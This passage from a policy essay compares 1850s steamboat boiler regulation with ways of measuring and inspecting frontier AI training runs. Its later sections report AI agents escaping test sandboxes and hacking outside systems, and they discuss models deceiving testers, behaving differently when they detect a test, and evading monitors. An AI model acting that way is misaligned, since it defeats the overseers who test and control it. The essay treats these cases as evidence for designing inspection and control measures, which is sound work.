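| Explosions | 74 | 103 | 47 |
| Deaths | 777 | 1,191 | 578 |
| Explosions per billion person-miles | 12.4 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Deaths per billion person-miles | 130 | 99 | 28 |

Burke and his critics were both describing real trends. Between the first two periods, deaths rose by about half, and newspaper readers would have noticed the increase. But travel doubled, so the risk of dying on a given journey fell by about a quarter.

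After the law, explosions fell by more than half while travel rose by about 70 per cent. The rate of explosions relative to travel dropped by 74 per cent, compared with 31 per cent between the two earlier periods. Individual explosions remained about as deadly, killing an average of 10 or 11 people in the first period and about 12 in each of the others. Bernhardt notes Denault's explanation that boats grew larger and more crowded, which put more people within reach of each blast.

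Langlois and colleagues also compare steamboats with cars. In 1845–52, steamboat explosions killed about 0.10 people per million person-miles, close to the 0.105 deaths per million vehicle-miles on American roads in 1943–47. This comparison makes steamboats look safer relative to cars than they were. It leaves out steamboat deaths from fires, collisions and sunken trees, and it measures road deaths per vehicle-mile even though many cars carried more than one person.

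### What the regression found

A before-and-after comparison counts improvements that were coming anyway as effects of the law. Langlois and colleagues tried to separate the law's effect from those improvements with a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributed to a result. Their factors were the passage of time, the average age of the fleet, how crowded the boats were, and whether the year was 1853 or later.

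The regression uses the logarithm of the explosion rate, so a coefficient of *b* multiplies the rate by e*ᵇ*. The coefficient for each passing year was −0.176, and e⁻⁰·¹⁷⁶ is about 0.84. With the age and crowding of the fleet held constant, the explosion rate therefore fell by 16 per cent a year, and the corresponding fall for deaths was 17 per cent. But boats were becoming more crowded, which raised the risk, and the actual explosion rate fell by only 4 or 5 per cent a year between the first two periods in the table.

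The switch for the 1852 law had a coefficient of −1.049 for explosions, a further drop of about 65 per cent, and −1.755 for deaths, a further drop of about 83 per cent. The estimate for deaths is much less certain because one explosion might kill two people and another 150. A similar switch for the 1838 law never had a statistically significant effect, meaning one too large to be easily explained by chance.

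Langlois and colleagues then repeated the analysis as if the law had come in other years. They found no significant effect for 1848 or 1850, and significant but weaker effects for 1854 and 1856 than for 1852. Using a different kind of regression, designed for counts of events, they also found a significant fall after the law.

They also estimated what the explosion rate would have been without the law by projecting forward from the years before it. The next table shows the projected and actual rates, and the number of explosions each corresponds to.

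| Year | Projected rate per billion person-miles | Actual rate | Projected explosions | Actual explosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 9.50 | 2.18 | 22 | 5 |
| 1854 | 8.12 | 4.29 | 19 | 10 |
| 1855 | 7.50 | 2.89 | 18 | 7 |
| 1856 | 6.36 | 1.15 | 17 | 3 |
| 1857 | 5.73 | 1.42 | 16 | 4 |
| 1858 | 5.58 | 1.81 | 15 | 5 |
| 1859 | 4.90 | 2.57 | 13 | 7 |
| 1860 | 3.73 | 2.16 | 10 | 6 |

The projection gives about 130 explosions over the eight years, but there were 47. At about 12 deaths per explosion, the difference is roughly 1,000 lives. A much cruder method, which assumes the rate would have fallen by another 31 per cent after 1852, as it did between the two earlier periods, gives about 123 explosions.

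The gap between projected and actual explosions shrinks from 17 in 1853 to 4 in 1860. If the projected rate had kept falling at the same pace, it would have reached the actual 1853 rate by about 1864. On that reading, the law brought the improvement roughly a decade earlier than it would have come anyway. But the projected rate falls by 12 or 13 per cent a year, far faster than the actual rate had been falling before the law, so the projection may understate how many explosions would have occurred without it.

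One of the draft's calculations contains a slip. Langlois and colleagues used a Chow test, which checks whether two separate equations, one for each period, fit the data much better than a single equation for the whole. The test compares the squared errors left over in each case. They subtracted one of these totals where they should have added it, and so printed a statistic of 5.3. The correct calculation is

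*F* = [(7.94 − (4.61 + 0.50)) ÷ 4] ÷ [(4.61 + 0.50) ÷ 28] ≈ 3.9

This is still above the cutoff of 2.71, so the conclusion holds, but by a smaller margin. The test has other weaknesses. The equation for the later period has four coefficients and only nine years of data, and it implies that crowding made explosions much rarer, which is hard to believe. The test also counts 1852 as a regulated year, although the boiler rules did not apply on the western rivers until January 1853.

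### What else changed around 1852

The regression can show that the explosion rate dropped at about the time of the law, but not that the law caused the drop, because steamboat equipment was changing too. Doctor pumps and glass water gauges both spread just before the law, and builders were replacing the cast-iron ends of boilers with wrought iron.

Boats also came to have fewer owners. Groups of five or more owned 31.5 per cent of western boats in 1840 but 14.3 per cent in 1860, while the share with a single owner rose from 17.3 to 27.4 per cent. Langlois and colleagues suggest that owners with fewer partners had more reason to train and supervise the crew because they bore more of the loss.

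None of these changes happened in a single winter, so they explain the long decline better than the drop from 16 explosions to 5. The switch for 1850 is some evidence against the pump as the main cause, but the estimate is imprecise. Its coefficient of −0.556 corresponds to a fall of about 43 per cent, and the estimate can't rule out either a fall that large or no effect. With only eight years of data after the law, a sudden drop can also be hard to distinguish from a steepening decline.

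It is even harder to say which part of the law mattered. Rules on gauges, pressure tests, licences, water levels and inspectors all took effect within a few months of each other. Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the hydrostatic test, but their regression uses a single on/off variable for all of these measures, so it cannot isolate the test's effect.

The inspectors' letters give some evidence that boats still exceeded the pressure limit after the law passed. In April 1853 Alfred Guthrie, the supervising inspector at Chicago, wrote to the Treasury that inspectors urgently needed test pumps and that many western boats were running at 175 to 200 psi. Guthrie was fighting to keep his post and may have exaggerated the disorder. But Bernhardt also found that inspectors after 1852 were content if they could hold boats to 170 psi, well above the standard boiler's limit of 110.

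So the pressure rules were only unevenly in force in the year explosions fell to five. Licensing had begun earlier and may explain more of that first drop, especially since inspectors were refusing licences to engineers known to drink heavily. Crews may also have taken more care because they knew someone was watching. The tests probably mattered more later. By 1857, according to the supervising inspectors, buyers were requiring them in contracts for new boilers.

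Congress exempted freight boats and towboats from the law, which created a possible comparison group. If explosions had declined on passenger boats but not on exempt boats, the case for the law would be much stronger, but the draft's totals do not separate the two groups. In 1858 the inspectors complained that newspapers blamed them for towboat explosions, which shows that exempt boats were still exploding but not how often.

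### The inspectors' own evidence

In August 1853, an engineer who had campaigned for the law claimed in a letter, printed in Scientific American as *The New Steamboat Law*, that no passenger had been killed or hurt on the Mississippi and its tributaries since January. The engineer put deaths in the same months of 1852 at more than 500. Denault's figure for deaths from explosions in all of 1852 is less than half that, so the engineer was either counting other accidents or exaggerating.

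The law's results looked worse in the New York district. *Steamboat Accidents*, published in Scientific American in 1853, reported that a burst flue on the *New World* killed seven people on the Hudson, although the engineer had a reputation for caution. The magazine suspected that the district's inspectors were not enforcing the law strictly, at least on lifeboats and life preservers.

In October 1857 the supervising inspectors published tables comparing western-river accidents in the five years before and after the law. They concluded that the law's benefits could "no longer be a matter of doubt". They were judging their own work, and they took their figures from *Lloyd's Steamboat Directory*, which White found slightly sensational and short on references. But Denault's data support them on explosions, which fell from 69 in 1848–52 to 29 in 1853–57, with deaths falling from 899 to 232.

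On 13 June 1858, the *Pennsylvania* exploded near Memphis and burned to the waterline. Scientific American's *Mississippi Explosions* reported that 250 of the 450 passengers died, and that western boats were again earning their old name of "floating coffins". That April, the magazine's *Burning of Steamboats* had already called accidents nearly as common as before 1852.

Yet Denault's data show five explosions in 1858, only one more than in 1857. The inspectors reported that most of that year's accidents were fires. The data also show only about 98 explosion deaths for the whole of 1858, which is inconsistent with 250 on one boat. Using the higher figure would bring the total for 1853–60 to about 730 deaths, but the death rate would still have fallen by more than 60 per cent since 1845–52.

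The inspectors called 1859 the best year since the law. Denault's data show 137 explosion deaths on the western rivers that year, more than in any other year after 1852. These claims may not conflict, because the inspectors were counting deaths from all causes. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* reported that explosions had killed far fewer people in 1860 than in any earlier year under the law. That was almost certainly wrong. Its own figures included 80 explosion deaths, plus 45 more on the *H. R. W. Hill*, while Denault found only 10 on the western rivers in 1853 and 20 in 1856. The error probably came from misreading a claim about total deaths.

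By 1860, collisions were killing more people than boiler explosions. They caused 308 deaths that year, 300 of them in the sinking of the *Lady Elgin* on Lake Michigan. Total deaths in 1860 are therefore a poor measure of how well the boiler rules worked.

### Why the answer came so quickly

Explosions were frequent enough to show within a few years whether the law was working. There were about 13 a year in 1845–52, and 5 in 1853. If explosions occurred independently at the earlier rate, a year with five or fewer would happen only about 1 per cent of the time, so a careful newspaper reader could have suspected by the end of 1853 that something had changed. Deaths were a less reliable measure, because they rose from 10 in 1853 to 114 in 1854 while explosions rose from 5 to 10.

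This kind of learning does not work for rare disasters. Suppose that without regulation, catastrophic accidents in frontier AI training would happen once every five years on average, and that a new law prevented 65 per cent of them. Over eight years, the chance of no accident would be 57 per cent with the law and 20 per cent without it. Eight years without an accident would be weak evidence that the law had worked, and few people would want to wait for more accidents to get better evidence.

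The obvious substitute is a record of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. On steamboats, these included boilers that split under the cold-water test and water levels that fell below the legal minimum without an explosion. In AI development, they might include a model that got around a restriction before staff stopped it, a failed attempt to steal a model's weights, or a dangerous ability that testers found only after the model was in internal use.

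A count of near misses would need to be compared with a measure of activity, as Denault's count of explosions was with person-miles. This measure could be the number of training runs, or the hours that AI agents spend working inside a company. The count would also have to start before any new rule took effect, to provide a baseline. It would help only if near misses and disasters had the same causes. River men had good reason to believe this about low water in boilers. For AI it is a guess, though a reasonable one for incidents such as models evading their restrictions.

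Another drawback of counting near misses is that people find more of them when they look harder. Explosions are obvious, but a company that doubles its monitoring staff may report twice as many near misses while becoming safer.

### What today's AI incident data can show

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing AI has to an accident rate per mile. Its incident index combines four series: reports in the public AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on matters such as harmful content and banned accounts. Its usage index tracks the number of users, messages and tokens processed, as well as business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index rose to 19 times its starting level, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent.

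The direction of the result is fairly robust, since the ratio still fell in 44 of the 45 combinations that left out one or two of the series. But there are only three yearly data points, and the index mixes real harm with misuse that companies blocked and claims not yet proved in court. The one comparison that takes both halves of the ratio from a single company is much less encouraging. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio fell by only about 12 per cent. Trout and colleagues point out that better detection may be hiding a larger improvement.

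They also think the worst incidents are becoming more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. Steamboats followed a milder version of this pattern. Explosions became rarer per mile, but the average explosion killed slightly more people. A falling rate is good news for everyday use, but it is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

The public databases behind such figures depend heavily on the press. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that these databases miss unreported cases and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone reports. It also advises reading its totals as counts of reported incidents, because one product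 can generate many reports and databases may list related events separately. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for cases of AI systems deceiving the people they work for, says that even a reported event can take weeks or months to reach a database.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes five steps that must happen before the public can count an AI incident: someone detects the harm, recognises that AI caused it, records it and reports it, and a database picks up the report. With a steamboat explosion, the first three happened almost at once, because much of a town might hear the blast and the wreckage left little doubt about the cause. Newspapers usually handled the other two.

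An accident during a training run could fail at any of the five. If a model successfully deceives its testers, nobody detects anything. If staff notice a problem, they may fix it and move on, and outsiders hear of it only if the company chooses to tell them. The break-in at Hugging Face did become public, but one known case doesn't give a rate without a count of how often similar models ran without trouble.

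Public records also lack the activity logs and system details that investigators would need to work out why something went wrong, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Developers can collect this information about their own systems but usually keep it private. Denault could rebuild the steamboat record 140 years later because newspapers and shipping registers had noted the lost boats. Nobody outside the companies could do the same for today's training runs, so a consistent record from before new rules begin may never exist unless the companies keep one.

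## What can be measured during a training run

A company that kept a record of a training run would first have to decide what to put in it. Developers can already count the operations a run uses, measure how well the model predicts text, test checkpoints, and examine some of the activity inside the model, but nobody knows which readings indicate danger.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the easiest quantity to check, because an inspector can work it out in two ways. Take a model with 200 billion weights that uses all of them on every token, and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in roughly four more operations when the software works out how to adjust it. At six operations per weight per token, the run needs

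6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The other calculation starts from the hardware. If the developer uses 10,000 chips and each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they do 4 × 10¹⁸ a second. At that rate, a training run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations takes 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days.

The developer's engineers supply the numbers of weights and tokens, while the numbers of chips and days can come from the data centre's logs, bills or power meters. To understate a run, a developer would have to falsify both sets of records consistently. Suppose the engineers declare the run above, but the data centre's records show all 10,000 chips busy for 80 days. At the same speed, the chips would have done about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 10²⁵ more than the engineers declared.

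An inspector should ask about a gap like that, but it would not prove cheating. Part of the run may have crashed and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, or engineers may have borrowed chips for experiments. The chips may also have run more slowly than the inspector assumed. If each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the declared run takes 42 days at 50 per cent of that speed and 69 days at 30 per cent. The inspector would therefore need a measurement of the chips' actual speed and have to accept small mismatches as normal.

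Design choices can cause bigger errors. Many models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights on each token. If the 200-billion-weight model used 40 billion at a time, the same text would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations and about ten days. Number format also matters, because chips work faster with 8-bit numbers than with the more precise 16-bit numbers. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov says chips are usually twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but 4.4 times as fast for Nvidia's Rubin chips. If an inspector guessed the wrong format, their estimate would be off by the same factor.

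Reinforcement learning makes the two figures harder to reconcile. Suppose the full 200-billion-weight model makes 100 attempts at each of a million tasks and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, or two trillion tokens in total. Writing takes only two operations per weight per token, so generating the attempts takes 8 × 10²³ operations. Training on every attempt would add 2.4 × 10²⁴, but training on only the most useful quarter would add 6 × 10²³. The inspector can't calculate the total without knowing how many attempts the developer used for training.

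Chips are also less efficient at writing, because the model produces one token at a time and the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. If their useful speed fell to a quarter of the earlier figure, the writing would take nine days instead of two. This work may look much like answering customers' questions to an outsider with a power meter.

The total also depends on where counting starts. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain one model and another 2 × 10²⁴ to turn it into each of five products. Each product has used 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations if the count includes the shared pretraining, but only 2 × 10²⁴ if it doesn't. California's SB 53, the narrower law that followed SB 1047 in 2025, adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. If a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, the small model benefits from computing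 that even a cumulative count may leave out.

### Why compute thresholds decay

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its developer extra duties. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, as SB 1047 would have. The 52-day run above exceeds the European threshold, but the same chips would need about 289 days to reach California's.

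Lawmakers like compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, when nobody can know the model's test scores. Compute also costs money and takes up buildings, so large amounts are hard to hide.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that this algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. If that rate continued, the compute needed to match a model that originally took 10²⁶ operations would fall like this:

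| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, or tenfold in about 15 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years). After that time, a training run just under the European threshold could match a model that was trained just over the Californian one. If steam had behaved like this, about 18 psi in 1854 would have been as dangerous as 110 psi in 1853.

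Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since provided evidence of this decay. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders had been getting even this simple quantity wrong, which is an argument for requiring developers to report it.

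According to backslashN, the figure includes reinforcement learning and is really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Smaller runs are easier to hide, as Shavit's inspection figures showed.

Nesov replied more cautiously that Kaplan had said "most" models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. Both numbers are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. A threshold remains useful as long as the most dangerous abilities first appear in runs above it, and it stops being useful some time later, when runs below it can produce the same abilities.

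The rate of decay may also differ between runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In the paper's invented example, a mixture of experts makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations 4 times as efficient. In that case, a small developer could not expect the full sixfold gain.

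If legislators lowered a compute threshold by a factor of six every year to keep up, 10²⁶ operations would become 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. The law would then cover companies with far smaller budgets, many of whose models would do nothing remarkable. Compute is more useful for deciding which developers to examine than for measuring what their models can do.

### Prediction error

Loss might be a better gauge than compute because it measures a result of training. If a more efficient algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a sixth of the compute, the loss still shows how much the model has improved.

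In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing shared limits on this quantity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of AI's progress comes from training better predictors of data, and that other methods mainly harness the intelligence this produces. Perplexity is another way of expressing the average loss, *L*:

perplexity = e*ᴸ*

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers measure perplexity on text kept out of the training data, since a model could have memorised the text it was trained on.

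OpenAI published this loss, also called log-perplexity, for 13 of its models. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports scores falling from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2.

Log-perplexity has fallen much faster since February 2026 than it did before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data, which showed a fall of about 0.022 a year until that month and 0.156 a year after it. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about four and a half years at the earlier rate and under eight months at the later one.

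Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not go past it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

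On 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. They would depend on how well people could watch and control the model, much as a boiler's limit depended on the strength of its iron.

### Kaplan's objections

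Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three problems with using it as a limit. First, loss leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability, while GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on capability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

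These scores rest on a method that Ho and colleagues developed and the research group Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's use of it, the method combines many benchmarks into one score through item response theory, which psychologists use for human exams. In its simplest form, the chance that a model with ability θ succeeds on a test of difficulty *d* is

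*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *d*)))

where *a* shows how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, so two models can have comparable scores even if they took different tests.

History supports Kaplan's objection, because a regulator who watched only the loss would have missed a speed-up in AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning.

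Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat with almost no downside. Changes to training can raise the loss without weakening the finished model. For example, a developer could move some of its programming data from pretraining to a later stage, and the pretrained model would then do worse on a test made of code.

The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has reported evidence that flawed ones helped cause some recent incidents. The 1838 steamboat law had a similar side effect, because opening the safety valves as it required lowered the water in the boiler as well as the pressure.

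Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 1,200. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67. The second model then seems to have gone past Pachocki's range, even though it is no better than the first.

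Dividing by the number of characters solves this problem. If the passage has 6,000 characters, both models score 0.2. The choice of text is harder to standardise. OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, which rivals can't use. A published test text could end up in training data. An official body could keep a secret text and run it through each company's models, much as the Treasury supplied uniform pumps for testing boilers.

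Even OpenAI's own series may have flaws. The company changed how it split text into tokens with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the series does not correct for this. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

Loss is still worth recording. When one company measures it on a fixed text, it tracks pretraining continuously and with little effort, and a sudden change in its trend would be a reason to test more often. Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

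Anthropic has begun to publish something close to the last of these. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so an inspector would want to check a sample by hand.

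### Testing checkpoints

A capability evaluation comes closer to measuring danger than compute or loss does, because it tests for a particular ability. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to find out whether a model could help with a biological attack. Novices simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and testers compare their success rates.

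Testers can rarely run trials with people on every checkpoint because these are slow and expensive, but automated questions and tasks are cheap enough to repeat. Testers may also have to train a freshly pretrained checkpoint further before testing it, or they will underestimate what the finished model could do.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to run such tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which accounts for better algorithms, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning. Later versions changed the schedule, but the original shows a weakness in any rule based on multiples of compute. In the 52-day run, compute reaches a quarter of its final total on day 13. The next fourfold increase ends on day 52, so the rule would allow 39 days without a test. The three-month deadline would fall after the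 run had ended.

A government could require a test every week or two, and after any sudden fall in loss. Quick tests could run on every checkpoint, with slower ones only when the quick tests' results changed. The rule would also have to cover reinforcement learning, where a model may gain abilities without much extra compute.

Limits can be set on test results. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. Applying such a limit requires judgement at every step. Suppose 2 of 20 novices succeed without a model and 5 of 20 succeed with it. Even if the model gave no help, random assignment would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in five. A larger trial would reduce the role of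 luck, but someone would still have to decide how much help is too much.

Tests also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent and GPT-4 86.4 per cent, but by 2025 GPT-4.1 had reached only 90.2 per cent. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent. Similarly, a steam gauge can't show further increases in pressure once its needle reaches the end of the dial.

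Developers use tests partly to show that a model cannot do something. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that companies justify releasing models partly by putting an upper bound on their risk. Failing a hard test is some evidence for such a bound, but the tests provide none once a model passes all of them. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

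The LessWrong post suggests testing models on problems nobody has solved. These problems let a test measure higher levels of ability, but models have begun to solve them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in September. A model's failure to solve a famous problem would also be weak evidence about whether it can break into a computer.

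### Looking inside the model

When a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. If they succeeded, an inspector could check the activations for signs of a dangerous plan before the model acted on it, instead of relying on what the model wrote.

A probe is one of the simplest tools for interpreting a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from cases where they know the answer, such as honest and deliberately false statements, and software finds a set of multipliers that separates the two groups. For a new case, the probe multiplies each activation by its multiplier, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is above a chosen level. Other tools turn activations into plain-language descriptions.

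In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that completely explaining how a model works has proved difficult, so the team is moving to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating activations into text has been more successful, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this as the basis of monitors on its working systems. But the team does not think these tools are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

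An alarm level is a trade-off between missing deceptive actions and flagging honest ones, not a limit. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of deceptive actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. If one action in 10,000 is deceptive, then in a million actions the monitor catches 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, so staff would need a second way to check them.

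The 90 per cent figure would be hard to establish. Researchers can measure it on deception they have staged, but they don't have a reliable collection of cases that arose naturally, especially from models more capable than today's. Makers of steam gauges could check them against a column of mercury, whose height gives the pressure directly, but interpretability tools have no such standard.

Anthropic's use of these monitors is still a good reason to include them in an inspection. An alarm can direct an inspector to a few hundred actions out of millions, but the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence.

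### No calculable bursting point

The biggest difference between a boiler and a training run is that an engineer could calculate roughly when a boiler would burst, while no one can make a similar calculation from a training run's compute, loss, test scores or activations.

Researchers can predict fairly well how much more compute will lower the loss, and a lower loss tends to mean a stronger model after pretraining. But they can't calculate from a model's general strength whether it will have a particular dangerous ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss curve. Pachocki got his range of 0.68 to 0.70 by extending a trend.

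The danger also depends on things outside the model. The same weights can do more harm with internet access, a bank account or a thousand copies working together than in a simple chat window. Better tools can make a model more capable after training, without changing any of the readings taken during training.

The strength of boiler plates and seams was uncertain too, but the size of that uncertainty was known, so Congress could choose a working pressure about a third of the likely bursting pressure. Nobody can choose a similar margin for AI without at least a rough idea of where the danger begins.

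Developers could instead set limits by experience. They would train a model slightly more capable than the last, study it for some months, and move the limit only if they found nothing seriously wrong. Pachocki's successive limits would work somewhat like this. The method is reasonable if problems start small and testers can find them without causing harm.

### Is there a cold-water test for AI?

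The hydrostatic test met that second condition, because cold water let inspectors exceed the working pressure without risking an explosion.

The closest AI equivalent to a boiler pressure test is a test in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The developer gives the model tools and a realistic task, then watches what it does. If it attacks a dummy server or copies fake secrets, nobody is hurt. Testers can also test the model beyond normal use by giving it better tools or more attempts than ordinary users would, or by using a version trained not to refuse.

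In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Axios reported that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, and the European Commission plans to investigate both companies, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report.

These cases show a limit of the comparison with cold water. Cold water put a boiler under the strain needed to test it, without the energy that made it dangerous. An AI test measures the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems, and the model can use that same ability to defeat the sandbox. Removing the ability would make the test safe but leave it with nothing to measure.

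Making a test more realistic can also make it less safe. An isolated sandbox is safer, but testers can't use it to see how an agent would behave on the open internet, and some models act differently when they detect a test. Connecting the sandbox to real systems gives a better test but puts those systems at risk. Boiler inspectors didn't face this tradeoff, because filling a boiler with cold water under pressure was a safe and fair test of its strength.

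Developers can limit the harm from an escape by placing one sandbox inside another, so that an agent that gets out of the inner one is still cut off from real systems. They can set the inner sandbox to raise an alarm if it is breached, then tell a model to try to escape and see how far it gets. This tests the barrier as well as the model, and a breach of the inner sandbox would be a useful warning if the outer one held. An inspector could require the developer to repeat the exercise whenever a new checkpoint did better on hacking tests, because a barrier that held an earlier version might not hold the new one.

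## Who would inspect, and with what powers

A good inspector understands the machine, has nothing to gain by passing it, can act on a bad result, and has the right to go aboard. Congress tried to provide all of this in 1852 with a small staff. Each of the 25 districts had two local inspectors, and their salaries and those of the nine supervisors totaled about $56,000 a year. By comparison, one large steamboat, the *Sultana*, cost $60,000 to build in 1863, according to The Civil War Monitor's *The Sultana Disaster*.

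### The steamboat inspectors' record

In 12 of the 25 districts, the U.S. Congress paid each local inspector $500 a year or less. An inspector on $300 in Norfolk or Galveston probably needed other work, but an inspection was void if he had an interest in the boat or was in business with someone who did. Small ports therefore had to find people who knew ships or boilers but did not depend on the local steamboat trade. Inspectors in New York and New Orleans earned $2,000, more than the $1,500 their supervisors earned.

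The supervisors' posts soon became political. In August 1853 an engineer who had helped promote the law complained to Scientific American that the government had replaced some of the best supervisors with people who knew nothing about the business. The engineer added that the supervisors in the eighth and ninth districts were said to be unable to stop a steamer's engines "to save their lives". Voulgaris, in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, places these districts at Chicago and at Black Rock, New York. The charge was hearsay from someone angry about the removals. If true, it was serious, because supervisors heard appeals and could overrule the local boards.

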